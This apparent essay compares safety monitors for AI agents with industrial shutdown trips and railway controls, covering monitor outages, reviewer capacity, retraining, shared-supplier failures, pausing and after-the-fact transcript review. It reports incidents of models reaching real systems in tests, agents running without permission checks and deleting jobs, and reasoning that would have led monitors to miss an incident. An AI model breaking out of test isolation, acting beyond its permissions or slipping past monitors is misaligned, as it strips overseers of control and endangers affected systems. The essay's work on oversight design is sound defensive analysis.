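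In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and examples withheld from the public led them to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly brief and relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but METR says nothing was redacted and the conclusions did not change.

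METR did not consider suspensions, but its reasoning applies to them. If the risk is low because the model's abilities are limited, a gap in monitoring that is tolerable with today's model could be much more dangerous with the next one. A limit on how long an AI monitor may be off should therefore stop applying whenever the developer replaces the model it watches, whereas a tank's limit can stay the same for years.

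Risk estimates for physical plants are also poor, but a plant can improve them over years of running the same equipment, while AI developers change both the monitor and the model every few months. The risk calculation is still useful for comparing options, because halving the length of a gap at least halves the risk if the demand rate is steady or rising. It is not reliable enough to justify a long suspension, so suspensions of AI monitors need short, fixed time limits.

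### People and volume

A person watching a tank has one level to follow, but the example company described earlier would need 417 reviewers to approve every action by its agents. Anthropic's search for further incidents covered 481 million transcripts, and an automatic first pass selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. A person reading the selected transcripts at one a minute would need more than 80 working years.

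One argument for human review is that dangerous behaviour is not always fast. The seven runs behind Anthropic's four incidents each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so someone checking hourly would have had at least ten chances to intervene in each. But that person would have needed to know which runs to watch and to recognise the danger in a long technical record. Holistic AI (2026), in a newsletter summarising the UK institute's tests, reported the institute's conclusion that human vigilance helped but was not a reliable barrier.

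A company running 1,000 agents cannot replace an AI monitor one for one with people. The railways' approach of slowing trains until the crew can cope works better here. The company can likewise cut the number of agents to ten, keeping those whose work cannot wait, and give each reviewer a few to follow.

### Repair and replacement

After repair, a trip that closes a valve when petrol reaches a certain height should work as it did before. But retraining a monitor changes its decisions, so there is no previous condition to restore.

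The contrast is not absolute, because the new switch at Buncefield did the same job as the old one but had a lever that the staff did not understand. Even so, an engineer could have listed every position of that lever, whereas nobody can list every request that a monitor should block. Someone must still prove that the protection works, but the proof for a monitor is statistical. Acceptance tests can give an estimate of how often it detects known kinds of danger, which leaves more doubt than watching a valve close.

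This affects when to lift the restrictions. The tank can return to full speed after one good test. But after a retrained monitor passes its tests, it makes sense to restore the agents' permissions in stages, starting with reversible actions.

### One supplier, many customers

Switching off the trip on one company's tank does not switch off the trips on other companies' tanks. But many companies rent the same AI monitor from one supplier, so a single fault can leave them all without it at once.

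Suppose 1,000 companies each lose their monitor for one hour a month and need three emergency reviewers during that hour. If the outages are independent, fewer than two companies are affected at once on average, and a shared pool of 15 reviewers is enough 99.7% of the time. If a supplier's fault causes all the outages at once, the companies need 3,000 reviewers, and the shared pool can cover only five of them, even though the total number of unmonitored hours is the same. An attacker who discovers the gap at one company can also use it against the other 999.

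Railways have a milder version of this problem, since one server outage can disable positive train control (PTC) across a whole network. Shared contractors can have the same effect as shared software. One outside partner built all the tests in which Claude reached real systems, so anyone who relied on that partner's isolation was exposed to the same mistake.

Central supply also has the advantage that a supplier that finds a fault can correct it for every customer within hours, while the owners of fuel depots had to inspect their switches one by one after Buncefield. This may outweigh the disadvantage for short faults that the supplier notices, but not for faults that go unnoticed. Customers therefore have a reason to send their own test requests and to keep a simple fallback that runs on their own computers, since a second model from the same supplier may fail at the same time as the first.

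### Spare copies and quick pauses

Developers have less excuse than plant managers for a planned gap in protection, because running a second copy of a monitor takes only computing capacity, while adding a second automatic shutdown to a plant requires another sensor and valve.

An identical copy of a monitor can cover for it during maintenance or a server failure, but will usually make the same mistakes when given the same input. Physical sensors of the same design may also share a flaw, but they wear out at different times. Only a different kind of check helps with dangers that the monitor cannot detect.

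Many AI operations are also easy to pause. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that, after its incidents, Anthropic temporarily stopped many tests that gave models internet access and added real-time monitoring to web-search tests that still needed a connection. Delaying a test slows research but puts nobody in danger. Most office and programming work is similar, so the case for stopping is stronger for these AI operations than for a commuter railway.

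Pausing an AI system is dangerous when its work cannot wait. Suppose a hospital uses one to decide which emergency patients a doctor sees first, and the system's monitor fails. If the hospital pauses the system, busy nurses have to rank patients by hand. If they wrongly delay one urgent patient in 200, and the unmonitored system would wrongly delay one in 1,000, then five times as many urgent patients are wrongly delayed during the pause as if the system had kept running.

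In process control, the equipment may need continuous adjustment. If an AI model controls the cooling of a chemical reaction and stops, the cooling valve may stay where it is while heat builds up. Pausing the model safely then requires an ordinary controller to take over or operators to shut the process down in stages. If neither option is ready, it may be better to keep the model running but narrow the range of valve positions it can choose, the equivalent of a speed limit. The operator has to prepare and test that limit before the monitor fails.

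How easily an AI system can be paused therefore depends on what it is connected to. A shop's chatbot and a reactor's controller could use the same model and monitor, yet need opposite settings.

### Checking the records afterwards

AI has another advantage in that stored messages can be checked after a safeguard has been off. After discovering the gap on its contractors' platforms, Anthropic ran a model over every message sent during the 11 months. According to The Next Web, the model flagged 1,197 transcripts, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from other deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the 378 tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. No one could review seven months without a fire alarm as thoroughly. The model may have missed some misuse, but its review is much better evidence than an absence of complaints.

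Anthropic could review the transcripts later only because it had kept them, and it did so only after someone noticed the gap. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi objects that the company did not notice its models' break-ins until events at OpenAI prompted it to look back. The first search also missed a set of transcripts with internet access, so an incident from January 2026 was not found until August. A company that plans to rely on replay should set a date for it in advance, as it would for a repair.

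The model's own account can also mislead a later check. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event. They caught the other incidents but would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to treat it as having no real stakes. Replaying the actions with and without the reasoning, and having someone review the differences, would reduce this danger but would take more computing.

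Some operations leave no record to replay. The agents that ran without permission checks on Anthropic's sensitive computers were also outside its monitoring, and staff found out about them only because jobs had disappeared. Anthropic believes the agent deleted those jobs by mistake, meaning to delete only its own, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this.
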